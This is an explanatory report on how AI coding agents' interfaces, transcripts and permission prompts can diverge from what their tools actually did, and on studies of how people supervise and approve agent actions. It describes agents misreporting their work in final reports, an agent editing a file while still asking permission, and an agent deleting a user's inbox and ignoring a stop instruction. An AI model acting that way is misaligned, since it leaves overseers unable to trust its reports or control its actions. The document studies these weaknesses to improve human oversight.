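# What AI agent interfaces show and what the agents' tools actually did

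## How a tool call becomes something on the screen

An AI agent combines a language model with software that can act on a computer by opening files, running commands, searching the web or sending messages. The model itself only produces text, so without tools it can describe sending an email but can't send one. According to *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". It outputs a structured request, other code carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation.

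A *tool* is an operation the software offers the model, such as reading a file or running a command. A *tool call* is the model's request to use a tool, with the arguments for it. The *harness* is the program around the model that carries out tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a harness, and Anthropic's glossary says "Claude is the model inside it." OpenAI's Codex is also a harness. The *transcript* is the harness's stored sequence of messages, calls and results for one session. The *interface* is what the person sees, such as a terminal window, a desktop app or a permission prompt. People who supervise agents mostly look at the interface, and a good deal of software sits between the interface and the tool's action.

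### One file read, from prompt to screen

Suppose a user opens a coding agent in a project folder and types, "What does this project do?" Holmwood (2026) followed a similar case in *Mind the Gap*, a security study of the logs that coding agents produce.

The harness does not pass on the question alone. As Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains for OpenAI's harness, it first assembles the definitions of the available tools, the rules on what the agent may do, the working folder and any standing instructions, and then adds the user's words. All of this goes to the model on the provider's servers. The model can answer straight away or request a tool. Here it requests one, in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data:

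```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "Read",
  "input": { "file_path": "README.md" }
}
```

The `id` identifies this one call, `name` picks the tool, and `input` holds the arguments. Nothing has touched the file yet.

When the request reaches the user's machine, the harness parses it and finds the code for `Read`. It may also tidy the arguments. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, Claude Code turns a relative path such as `README.md` into a full one before any custom checks run. Reading a file inside the project folder normally needs no permission from the user, so the harness opens it.

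The harness then writes a *tool result*. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies that the result repeats the call's id, so that software can match the two, and can include content and an error flag. The application fills in all of these fields. The model sees the file only through this text, which Claude Code has already edited by putting a number in front of every line. If the file is longer than 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the model by default receives only the first page, with a notice that Anthropic's tools reference calls "PARTIAL view".

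Next, the harness sends the conversation back to the model with the call and its result added. The model might then request another file. The loop continues until a response contains no tool call, only a message to the user, such as "This is a program for resizing images. I read the README to find out." This message is the *final report*. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same process in five steps, so it is not specific to one vendor.

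The harness also draws the screen during this process. According to Bolin, Codex receives the model's output as a stream of small events, using some for the text on the display and turning others into entries in the next request to the model. The display and the model's history are therefore built separately from the same stream, and either can omit something the other includes. For the file read, the user might see only the line "Read 1 file", with the contents collapsed. In Claude Code, clicking a collapsed tool result expands it, according to Anthropic's documentation. The harness also appends each message, call and result to the transcript. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes this transcript as a plain-text file on the user's machine.

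The provider runs some tools instead of leaving them to the harness. Anthropic's servers run Claude's web search, for example, and the search is usually over by the time the reply reaches the harness, which can then store what the provider sent.

### Seven accounts of one action

Even this small job yields seven separate accounts of what happened.

| Account | Who or what writes it | In the README case |
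|---|---|---|
| What the model asked for | The model | A call to `Read` with the path `README.md` |
| What ran | Nobody, unless someone has set up recording on the machine | The harness opened the file at its full path |
| What came back | The tool | The contents of the file |
| What the model received | The harness | Numbered lines, possibly only the first page |
| What the transcript holds | The harness | The call and its result, with matching ids |
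| What the screen displayed | The interface code | "Read 1 file" |
| What the final report stated | The model | "I read the README to find out." |

What ran is the awkward row. It is an event, and the other six rows are texts about it or around it. In practice most people use the transcript as a stand-in. For a file read that is reasonable, since the harness opened the file itself and stored what it found. For a shell command the stand-in is weaker, and for a request to an outside service it is weaker again, because the harness then stores whatever the other program chose to return. (Logs from the network, the harness and the operating system can fill some of this gap, and each has its own blind spots.)

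Only two of the rows come from the model. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), which compared agents' words with their logs across thousands of coding sessions, makes the same distinction. The agent writes its plan and its closing report, while the harness logs tool calls as the agent makes them. The log can still contain a little narration, because a shell command in Claude Code can carry a short description of its purpose, also written by the model. Someone reading the log should rely on the command and treat the description as a claim.

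The accounts can differ by design. Claude Code lets users and administrators attach *hooks*, which are handlers that fire at fixed points in a session, and different hooks change different accounts:

- A hook that fires before a tool runs can rewrite the arguments, so that something other than the model's request takes place.
- A hook that fires afterwards can replace the output before the model receives it. Any files the tool wrote stay written, and telemetry (records of events that software sends to a monitoring system while it runs) keeps the original output.
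- A hook on the display can change the agent's messages on the screen and nowhere else. The transcript and the model keep the original wording.

Anthropic suggests using the display hook for legitimate purposes such as hiding internal server names and API keys (the secret codes that give a program access to a service). If a company has installed such a hook, its users may see a final report on the screen that differs from the stored version.

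Records of the same command can also differ when nobody has configured anything. Holmwood ran Claude Code on Windows and found that the harness ran the model's command in the middle of a longer script, never as written. The script also set text encodings and wrote the current folder's path to a temporary file. The harness's telemetry contained only the command as the model wrote it. In another run, the model's command included a placeholder for the computer's name. The telemetry kept the placeholder, while the operating system's record had the real name, because the placeholder was replaced only when the command ran.

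When a successful command prints more than a set amount, Claude Code gives the model a preview and the path of a file with the rest. If the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, called a *subagent*, it receives only the subagent's final result, which is itself a report by a model, and none of the subagent's tool calls. Once a session grows long, the harness compacts it by replacing the earlier conversation with a summary. A final report written after that may rely on the summary of the early tool results, even though the results themselves are still in the transcript.

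### Divergence and its three forms

*Divergence* here means a difference between what the interface or final report conveys about an action and what the software executed. An interface or report can omit, alter, or invent something. A hypothetical case can illustrate all three. A user asks an agent to fix a broken link in a 900-line README. The agent reads the first 200 lines, changes the link, and deletes an old page the link used to point to.

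- *Leaving out*: the final report mentions the repaired link and is silent about the deleted page.
- *Altering*: the final report contains the sentence "I read through the whole README", when the agent read 200 lines of it.
- *Inventing*: the final report contains the sentence "I checked that the new link works", when no tool call ever opened the link.

Altered claims, invented actions and omissions take different amounts of work to establish. A reader can confirm an altered claim by finding one call and comparing its arguments with the sentence. Confirming an invented action requires searching the whole record, including the subagents' transcripts, because a subagent may have opened the link without the call appearing in the parent's transcript. To find omissions, a reader has to start from the record and check it against the report, whereas most people start from the report.

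Omissions count as divergence under the definition, but every summary leaves things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that final reports referred to about one action in eleven, and nobody would want a report that listed every action. How much an omission matters depends on whether the missing item would have changed what the reader did next. Knowing about a deleted page might well change that, but knowing that the agent looked at the same configuration file a fourth time would not.

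### True lines that mislead

A line on the screen can be accurate and still mislead the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code by default collapses calls to outside services into a line such as "Called slack 3 times", which the user can expand with a keystroke. That line would appear whether the agent searched a Slack workspace three times or posted three messages to a channel full of customers. A user who has just asked the agent to look something up will probably assume it searched, even if it posted messages.

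Like Claude Code, Snowflake's coding agent shortens what it shows. *CoCo CLI keyboard shortcuts* lists a compact mode, which summarizes operations, as the default, with the complete inputs and outputs one keystroke away. Shortening is defensible, since a screen that printed every result in full would be unreadable. But checking that a line is true is too weak a test for a display. A better test is whether the line would change if the agent had done something the user would object to. "Called slack 3 times" fails that test, and a line that named the channel and the operation would mostly pass it.

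### What divergence is not

An agent can report its actions accurately and still leave the user with a false belief. For example, a project's README may give the licence as MIT while the licence file contains the GPL. If the agent answers, "The README gives the licence as MIT," the user knows what the agent found but has the wrong idea of the licence. Another agent might write, "I checked the licence file, and it is the GPL," without ever opening the file. It would be right about the licence but wrong about what it did. A test that scores only the answer would pass this second agent and fail the first, honest one, so checking answers cannot replace checking actions.

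Divergence is also a separate problem from whether a model's stated reasoning matches the process that produced its answer. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and researchers cited by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich have found that the reasoning and the process can differ. The two problems are related, since in both cases a model generates the description and the behaviour alike, but they need different evidence. If an agent writes "I opened the README because it usually explains a project", the transcript can show whether it opened the README, but no record of tool calls can show whether that was the reason.

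Establishing that an agent's report diverges from what its tools did requires only the claim and a record of the action, not a finding about intent. For example, an agent might request a full README, receive only the first page, and report, "I read through the whole README." The model may have missed the notice that the view was partial, or compaction may have removed the notice before the model wrote its report. The model may have produced a stock phrase that usually follows a read, or, conceivably, it may have been deceiving the user. In all of these cases, the report is wrong because the transcript contains only one page of the file.

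An agent's report can be wrong without any intent to deceive. In versions of Claude Code before 2.1.208, when the search program rejected a badly formed pattern, the harness returned "No files found" instead of an error, even if the files contained the text. An agent that then reported "I searched the project and found no uses of this function" was repeating its tool result faithfully. The report matched the transcript, but both were wrong because the search had failed. Someone who looked only for dishonest agents would have found no problem with this session, yet the user might have deleted a function that the project still needed.

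Whether a mismatch was intended affects how to respond to it. A fault in the harness calls for a software update, while a model that misreports its work under many different harnesses needs a different response. But judging intent requires many sessions and controlled comparisons, and it can only start from mismatches that someone has already established.

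## Reading a live view that groups and shortens activity

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in an hour, but a terminal window has room for only a few dozen lines, so live views shorten what they display. The methods differ in what they remove and how easily the user can get it back. For example, the user can open a folded result with one keypress but normally can't see the model's raw reasoning.

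### What each method removes

Grouping replaces several calls with a count, such as "Read 3 files" or "Searched for 1 pattern". The count drops the file names, the search terms and the order in which the agent looked. In Claude Code the names do appear for a moment. According to *Show File in Collapsed Read*, a third-party patch that restores them, the harness shows the paths while the calls are running and discards them when the row collapses. Someone watching at the time can catch names that a person coming back to the desk can't. (The patch does some shortening of its own: beyond three files, it prints one path and "+ N more".)

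A missing file name can also be a bug, and the screen looks the same as when a designer removed the name on purpose. In January 2026, users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported that the lines showing file reads had lost their file names (*In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*). Cursor's staff suspected that one user's add-on tool server, which made a great many calls, was disrupting the display.

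Folded detail is still available with a key press or a click. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, a guide to Claude Code's controls, Ctrl+O opens the expanded conversation and Ctrl+E shows all of its content. In the full-screen version of the interface, the terminal's own search can't find text in the conversation. From the expanded view, however, pressing `[` writes the whole conversation into the terminal as ordinary text, with all tool output expanded, and pressing `v` opens it in a text editor.

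If the user closes a compacted session and resumes it, scrolling up stops at a row labelled "Conversation compacted", and the earlier messages exist only in the transcript file. Several outside tools read these files directly. Willison's *A new way to extract detailed transcripts from Claude Code* describes one that turns a session into web pages with the full details. fooxytv's *Verbose* describes another that follows the file as it grows, so a second window can show what the live view folds away.

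Some views cut long output instead of folding it. In a November 2025 copy of the open-source harness Crush, the file that displays tool calls, *renderer.go*, sets a limit of ten lines. If an edit produces a 60-line diff (a list of the lines added and removed), the user sees the first ten lines and then "… (50 lines)", with no description of what was cut. If the first ten lines show a typo correction and the hidden lines remove a security check, the whole edit would look like a typo correction.

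Crush gives the least space to tool calls made inside a subagent. It prints each one as a single line with a status icon, the tool's name and shortened arguments, and leaves out the result. For a background command, the line includes any description of the job but not the command itself, because Crush shows the command only in the body of a call, and subagent calls have no body.

Recent updates to Claude Code have made subagents easier to inspect. On 6 November, the `/tasks` screen gained a row called "Earlier in this session", from which the user can reopen a finished subagent (Anthropic, 2026). An update on 3 November fixed an omission in auto mode, where an automatic check replaces the permission prompt. Previously, if that check returned no answer about a subagent's tool call, the main view showed nothing.

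The model's reasoning is shortened more than anything else on the screen. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the thinking text that a Claude model returns is always a summary, never the raw chain of thought, and many models return none by default. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* adds that a different model writes the summary. As of April 2026, Claude Code also turned the summaries off by default in interactive sessions and showed a collapsed stub, according to *Settings Best Practice*, a third-party guide. dsebastien, who keeps public notes on the tool, dates this default to about version 2.1.69 and says it was meant to reduce delay. The setting affects only the display, not the model's reasoning.

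A folded tool result can still be read on disk, but omitted reasoning cannot. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, opened a stored session and found a 600-character signature in place of the reasoning text. The signature contains the reasoning in encrypted form, and Anthropic has the key. A user who wants even the summaries has to turn them on before the work begins.

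### The "Read 3 files" dispute

Early in 2026, version 2.1.20 of Claude Code stopped printing the path of each file the agent read and the pattern of each search. It printed lines such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern" instead. Developers objected on GitHub, where one issue about the missing names collected at least 184 reactions, and then on the forum Hacker News.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads its development at Anthropic, first defended the change as a way to focus on edits and command output, and asked people to try it for a few days. In February he explained it at more length on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He wrote that when Claude Code first came out, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By the time of the dispute, Opus 4.6, the newest model, often ran for minutes, hours or days. Longer runs meant more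 tool calls, and users often complained that the output was overwhelming. Terminals made this worse because they have little space and only one font size, and some draw text very slowly. Anthropic's staff had used the new view for more than a month before its release, and Cherny reported, without giving figures, that most users preferred it.

Many replies came from people who had used the file names to steer the agent. One developer often spotted the agent reading the wrong files, interrupted it and supplied the missing context, which saved thousands of tokens. A chief technology officer described a large shared codebase in which files with "payment" in their names belong to different parts of the business. The officer wanted to watch the first three seconds of reading, confirm that the agent was in the right place, and move on to another session. Another user missed the visible thinking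 because it showed when to step in, which was often when the model wrote that it needed to look into several things and then didn't.

Others asked what the count was for. One asked what to do with the information that Claude had read two files, and another thought a spinning icon would be just as useful. Cherny replied that the view had to strike a balance, and that models were not yet trustworthy enough for the interface to hide everything. His reply gives a reason not to show less, but it doesn't explain what a user can do with the count.

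Commenters also disputed his point about slow terminals. They said terminals have been able to print about a megabyte of text a second for decades, and blamed Claude Code's own drawing code. Cherny said in the same discussion that Anthropic had recently rewritten that code, so the expanded view could show more messages at once. The speed problem was therefore at least partly Anthropic's to fix, though his point about the lack of space is harder to dispute.

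A screen-reader user, who works for an accessibility company, told Boris Cherny that the change had removed a function for them, not just a convenience. A sighted person can skim past text, but a screen reader speaks each line in turn. Without the view with names, which had given them a usable amount of detail, they had to choose between "no information" and "all information". In July 2026 Anthropic added a screen-reader mode that replaces the visual layout with plain linear text. Agentpedia's *Claude Code Screen Reader Mode* lists its labels, numbered menus and terminal bell, which all help with layout, whereas the February complaint was about missing content.

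Anthropic responded by changing verbose mode, an existing setting for people who wanted more output. The objectors at first found it far too noisy because it printed the model's thinking and the subagents' output as well as the file paths. Over several rounds of changes, Anthropic cut it down until it mainly restored the file paths, and moved the thinking, subagent output and hook output behind Ctrl+O. Users who had asked for a simple switch for file names now more or less had one, but its name suggested something else. Several of them kept rejecting it without realising that it had changed. Cherny conceded that "in hindsight, we probably should have renamed it."

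The meaning of `verbose` has since changed again. Anthropic's *Settings reference*, as of November 2026, defines it as showing the full input and output of every tool call. A user who remembers having verbose mode on may have seen quite different things depending on the month, so anyone reconstructing what was on the screen needs the version number.

### Cursor's density setting

A smaller version of the same argument took place over Cursor in August 2026. In a post on the company's forum, *Not being able to see what the agent is doing is making me nervous*, the user abdoomalik worried that "we code blind" now. abdoomalik estimated that the agent began almost half of requests with a wrong assumption, and said that watching it work had made it possible to stop the agent before the mistake spread across several files.

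A member of Cursor's staff answered that the agent still streamed its thinking, tool calls and edits, and that the user could still interrupt it, but that the Agents window now grouped this activity more densely by default, which put the detail behind a click. The staff member said the user could open the collapsed "Thinking" row while the agent worked by clicking its arrow. The user could also drag a slider called Tool Call Density, under the appearance settings for agent conversations, towards "Detailed" to see edits and terminal commands as they happened. The user found the slider and was satisfied.

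Cursor's slider is close to what the people who objected to Claude Code's change had wanted, since it adjusts the tool calls separately from the reasoning. But abdoomalik had missed both controls and believed the detail was gone. If a new default comes with no on-screen notice, it has much the same effect as a removal on users who miss the controls. One person who replied to Cherny had asked for such a notice, to run for a few days after the change and explain how to bring the names back.

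### What current defaults show

Claude Code, Cursor and Snowflake's agent all shorten their display of activity by default. In Claude Code, as of November 2026, each tool call collapses to a short summary, such as the command and a count of its output lines. Readers can tell from the count that a command printed a lot, but not whether any of it was an error.

Two other Claude Code displays are even shorter. By default, a user who returns to the terminal after a few minutes away sees a one-line recap of the session. The optional focus view shows only the last prompt, a one-line summary of the tool calls with counts of changed lines, and the final response. This leaves the user almost nothing to check the agent's report against. Anthropic notes that the focus view setting carries over from one session to the next.

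Whether a display setting persists also affects what people think they are looking at. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design*, a design document for the coding agent Qwen Code, contrasts Claude Code's Ctrl+O view, which resets when the program restarts, with Qwen Code's compact setting, which is saved. A Qwen Code user who changed the setting months ago may have forgotten that there is another view.

A live view can also mislead users into blaming the agent for edits it didn't make. After a shell command in a Git repository, Claude Code can display the files that changed while the command ran, and in some permission modes it may do so by default. Anthropic warns that the command did not necessarily change every file listed, because another program or command may have been writing at the same time.

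### Cutting for the person and cutting for the model

The cuts described so far change only what the person sees. The harness shortens the model's copy of a result under separate limits, because long results use up the limited amount of text the model can take in at once.

The cut to what the screen shows is independent of the cut to what the model receives. The agent may have received all 50 lines that Crush shows as "… (50 lines)", and a user who expands a long log may find an error that never reached the model.

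When a command finishes in the background, Claude Code sends the model a notification. Since 9 November 2026, if the command is longer than 1,000 characters, the notification includes only the command's start and end, according to Anthropic's changelog. The result the model receives when it stops a background task now has the same limit. The limit applies to the command's text, not its output. This usually matters little, because the model wrote the command and still has the full text earlier in the conversation, but that text may be gone after compaction. Commands this long are often small scripts, and the important step, such as a deletion, may well be in the missing middle.

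The harness writes a background command's output to a file, which the model can open later with the `Read` tool. Claude Code also automatically moves most commands to the background if they reach their time limit, and since 4 November it has done the same after three minutes for commands run by a background subagent. A record that one of these commands started doesn't show whether the model saw its output. To check, the reader can look for a later call that opens the output file.

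Limits also change between versions. Until early November, if the model asked for a file that had not changed since its last read, Claude Code could return a short note to that effect instead of the contents. Anthropic removed the note on 3 November. A transcript from October may therefore contain a successful read with no file text in it, and the text will be in an earlier result. (Monitoring systems cut long values too, under limits of their own.)

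### One failed test in 1,200 lines

A constructed example shows how these cuts combine. An agent runs a script containing twelve groups of software tests. Each group prints 100 lines: a heading, 98 test results and a total. The complete log has 1,200 lines of 40 characters, or 48,000 characters. One test in the seventh group fails, and its result is on line 640. That group's total, on line 700, is "97 passed, 1 failed".

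Because of a flaw, the script reports success or failure only for its last group, so the harness registers a successful command. The last line of the log is "98 passed, 0 failed".

Suppose the live view shows the first ten lines of a tool's output, as in Crush, and the harness gives the model the first and last 4,000 characters, a notice that the middle was cut, and the path to a file containing the full output. At 40 characters a line, the model gets 100 lines from each end.

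| Place | Contents | Contains the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Live view | Lines 1–10, then "… (1190 lines)" | No |
| Model's copy | Lines 1–100 and 1,101–1,200, with the notice | No |
| Stored transcript | The call and the same 200 lines | No |
| Output file | Lines 1–1,200 | Yes, on lines 640 and 700 |

The person sees a heading and nine passing tests, while the model receives 200 of the log's 1,200 lines, which contain two complete groups with no failures. If the model then reports "All tests pass", it has ignored the notice and generalised from those 200 lines to the whole log. Searching the transcript for "1 failed" finds nothing, and expanding the result on the screen doesn't help if the harness kept only the shortened version. The output file, if it still exists, shows whether any test failed.

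If the harness instead stores the full output in the transcript and cuts only the copy it sends to the model, the search finds the failure immediately. The reader may then conclude that the agent saw the failure and hid it, even though lines 640 and 700 never reached the model. Before using a transcript to judge an agent's honesty, a reader needs to know whether the stored tool results are from before or after the cut. A truncation notice in a stored result is a good sign that it is the shortened version, but the absence of a notice is weaker evidence that the result is complete.

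Sending the model the whole log would take roughly 12,000 tokens, at four characters per token. That is manageable once, but twenty such runs in a session would take 240,000. Fixing the script would take fewer tokens. If the script printed a combined total on its last line and reported failure whenever any group failed, the part of the log that the model receives would include the failure. A view that keeps only the first ten lines would still not show it.

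### Overload against visibility

Cherny's concern about overload is reasonable. If the view printed everything, twenty runs of that test script would put 24,000 lines on the screen, and a deleted file would be easy to miss among them. One person in the discussion with Cherny wanted the view to show even less, with an option to hide all of the code and keep only summaries, plans, decisions and questions. The screen-reader user also wanted less noise, because every extra line took time to hear.

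But overload is mainly a reason to leave out file contents, and most of the objectors were asking for file names. The patch in *Show File in Collapsed Read* changes "Read 3 files" to "Read 3 files (src/foo.ts, src/bar.ts, src/baz.ts)", which still fits on one line. A user who sees the names can stop an agent that is in the wrong folder. Reading 200 paths in a row would be tiresome, so grouping is useful in long runs, especially if the line gives the folder as well as the number of files.

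The evidence on what users want is thin on both sides. Cherny cited a majority but gave no numbers, and people who complain on a forum are not a representative sample. Nobody in either dispute measured whether users who could see the file names caught more mistakes. The complaints do show that people use the live view for different jobs. The technology officer needed a few seconds of detail at the start, while the person who wanted the code hidden did not plan to intervene at that level. No single default suits both, which favours an adjustable control like Cursor's.

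The choice of live view matters when a user is deciding whether to stop an agent that is still working. It matters much less for working out afterwards what the agent did, because collapsing a row on the screen does not delete the call from the transcript. A user who plans to rely on the live view for that decision should set the level of detail before the run, then give the agent a harmless task and check that file names and command text appear.

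## Approving and supervising actions from the screen

A user watching a live view has to notice a bad action and stop the agent in time. With a permission prompt, the harness instead holds any tool call the model requests that the user's settings don't already allow, until the user answers a question such as "Allow this command?" The answer may be the last human check before the action runs, so it matters what the user has agreed to.

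### What an approval has to cover

An approval prompt gives the user a real decision only if it shows the exact action in full before the action runs, and a "yes" runs only that action. If the prompt shows `rm -r build`, which deletes the folder `build`, a "yes" should delete that folder and nothing else.

Designers of digital signatures face the same problem and call their requirement "what you see is what you sign". Software computes a signature from the bytes of a file and the signer's secret key, but the signer reads only what a program draws on the screen. If the file contains hidden text or a field that changes with the date, the signature may be valid for something the signer never saw. To prevent this, trusted software has to display the content, and the signature has to cover what it displayed.

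*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) applies similar ideas to agents, calling them "effect binding" and "trusted rendering". Effect binding ties an approval to one specific effect, so a changed call needs a new approval. With trusted rendering, software that the agent can't influence draws the approval prompt. In tests on 97 harmless tasks, every design with binding completed all of them, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. These tests show that binding need not interfere with work, but they don't show that people read the prompts, because the approvers were simulated.

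*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a paper on security incidents at AI companies, points out that reviewers also need time to decide and the authority to refuse. Even an exact approval prompt is of little use to an employee who has too many to read carefully.

### How prompts fail in ordinary use

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), ChatGPT Actions and, by default, the agent Manus display "Allow this action?" without showing the action or any context. Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. This is better than a description written by the model, but the user still has to work out what the command does.

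A short command can do much more than its text shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analysed 290 reports involving agents and files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`. Approving this command permits whatever code `setup.py` contains, and the agent may have written that file a minute earlier. If the file changes after the user approves the command but before it runs, the same command does something else. In 31 of the reports, the prompt showed a command without making its effect on the files clear. To show the full action when a command runs a script, the prompt has to include the script's contents.

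A user who approves a 60-line command in a 24-line terminal window may not see a deletion on line 50. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic changed the "Recently blocked" list in Claude Code's `/permissions` screen, where a user can approve calls that the harness has stopped. Users can no longer approve a call from this list if they can't read it in full, including when the terminal is too short to show it. The change doesn't cover every permission prompt, but the same rule would be sensible for all of them, since the user can usually enlarge the window or open the text elsewhere.

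An approval prompt can also come too late. On Google's AI developer forum, a user of the company's Antigravity editor, running Gemini 3.1 Pro, described an agent that wrote "Shall I proceed?" and edited a file in the same turn (*Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*). The edit happened while the user was still reading the proposal. This is one user's report, and it quotes the agent's explanation that it had bundled the question and the tool call into one message. The explanation is itself only model output, but it is plausible because a question in a message doesn't stop a tool call in the same message from running.

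The model wrote the question in that case, whereas permission prompts come from the harness, but the two can look much alike on the screen. A user who isn't sure which one they are seeing can request a harmless edit, leave the question unanswered, and check whether the file changes.

Telling the agent to ask first has the same weakness. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Unlike an instruction, which the model may not follow, a permission rule is code that runs whatever the model writes.

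An agent can act without showing a permission prompt, even when the user has set a rule to ask. Claude Code can load add-ons called mods, some of which Claude writes itself. Since 9 November, tool calls made by a mod itself have raised no prompt, regardless of ask rules, though rules that deny an action still apply. Attackers can also manipulate prompts, so reassuring wording isn't evidence that an action is safe.

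### How often people approve

Yan tested what people do when the prompts are clear. In an online study, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of the actions, such as booking an airport ride. The other 7 went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Each prompt described the action in plain language and gave the data, recipient or amount involved.

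One group of 34 people had to decide on every action. They approved 96 of the 238 prompts for actions beyond the tasks, or 40%. These approvals include 30 for a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might welcome. Without the call, the rate is 66 of 204, or 32%. Twelve people let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages. On average, each person spent 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision.

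A second group of 35 set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. This group blocked fewer of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off until a prompt appeared, and then approved 133 of 199 such prompts (67%). They still reported high control, as the other groups did.

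Comparing 40% with 67% requires some care because people in the second group saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask", and Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment. Neither group risked their own money or messages, so people may have been more relaxed than they would be at home. Still, people approved many actions that the tasks didn't call for, even though the prompts had none of the faults described above.

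Evidence from real work suggests that reviewers approve more of an agent's changes as they review more of them. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined reviews of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that wait for someone's approval. Over time, the approval rate for changes by GitHub's Copilot agent rose 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers, and the rate for the agent Devin rose 3.8 points among 95. Of the reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five points, 65% became more willing to approve and 35% became less willing.

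The paper's analysis of the effort reviewers put into comments points more towards habituation (responding less to something the more often it appears) than towards reviewers having learned that the agents' work was good. The figures don't apply directly to permission prompts, because reviewers usually spend more than a few seconds on a pull request.

Some people stop answering prompts altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports about agents and files, the agent's actions had automatic approval, for example through "YOLO mode", which allows everything. Users accepted the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. (These are reports of trouble, so they don't show what share of all users do this.)

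In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and they warn against treating it as a stable preference. A harness that offers "always allow" after the tenth "yes" may be turning a tired user's habit into a permanent rule.

An approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well people supervise an agent. A rate of 95% could mean that people aren't reading the requests, or that the agent almost always asks to do sensible things. Telling these apart requires knowing how often people refuse the actions they should refuse. Yan could calculate this because the study labeled in advance which actions went beyond the tasks, whereas a company's ordinary approval log has no such labels.

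An obvious response is to reduce the number of prompts. A harness can let commands run without asking inside a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The protection then depends on someone having set up the sandbox correctly.

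*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a tiring reviewer too often can make an agent less safe. *Approve What, Exactly?* explored the same idea in a simulation, where the ranking of prompting policies changed with the assumptions about fatigue. The simulation therefore supports only the conclusion that fewer prompts help if the important ones are kept.

Claude Code offers a small example of an approval prompt that interrupted too much work. On 3 November, Anthropic added a check that asked the user before a web or shell call sent the user's account email address over the network. Six days later, it narrowed the check to one kind of shell command, which the harness now blocks without asking the user. Other commands no longer stop at the prompt, and neither do scheduled runs, which may have nobody there to answer.

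### What people catch while supervising

Developers spend little time watching agents work, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them also from Microsoft. The developers put most of their effort into instructions and plans before the agent ran and into review afterwards. During the run, they mostly glanced at the agent and spotted trouble through indirect signs, such as the run taking unusually long.

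Many developers relied on substitutes for reviewing the work itself. They treated the agreed plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and tended to trust the agent more in areas they didn't know. One developer read and approved every line of serious code. The researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, which seems fair for small tasks with good tests. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, but the same habits are riskier with agents that run for hours.

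Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, observed four software engineers who each used the coding agent Cline to write a script for processing Excel files. The engineers paid close attention during planning, but two looked away from the laptop while the agent worked. Afterwards none could correctly say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first function did. Sitting through the session didn't ensure that these engineers could accurately describe what the agent had produced. The study is too small to show how common this is, with only four people and one task, and an engineer with a correct spreadsheet may not need to know the number of functions.

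*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that measured how many faults people miss. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each worked on six programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. In two of the tasks the fault was silent, meaning the code broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

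Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent predicted success better than confidence did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with agents made no measurable difference.

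A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the pattern holds more widely, supervisors are less likely to notice errors by an agent that is usually right.

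The experiment concerned faults in code, not harmful actions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the supervision of actions more directly in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, in which 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four oversight strategies. The agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies didn't improve people's ability to correct such actions, once visible, by as much. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognise that the moment called for a judgement. Approving a plan may therefore prevent some problematic actions, but it doesn't replace a check at the risky step.

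### More detail and better displays

People often assume that an agent is easier to supervise when it shows more of its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, that tested different displays. All the participants worked at a large technology firm and used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser.

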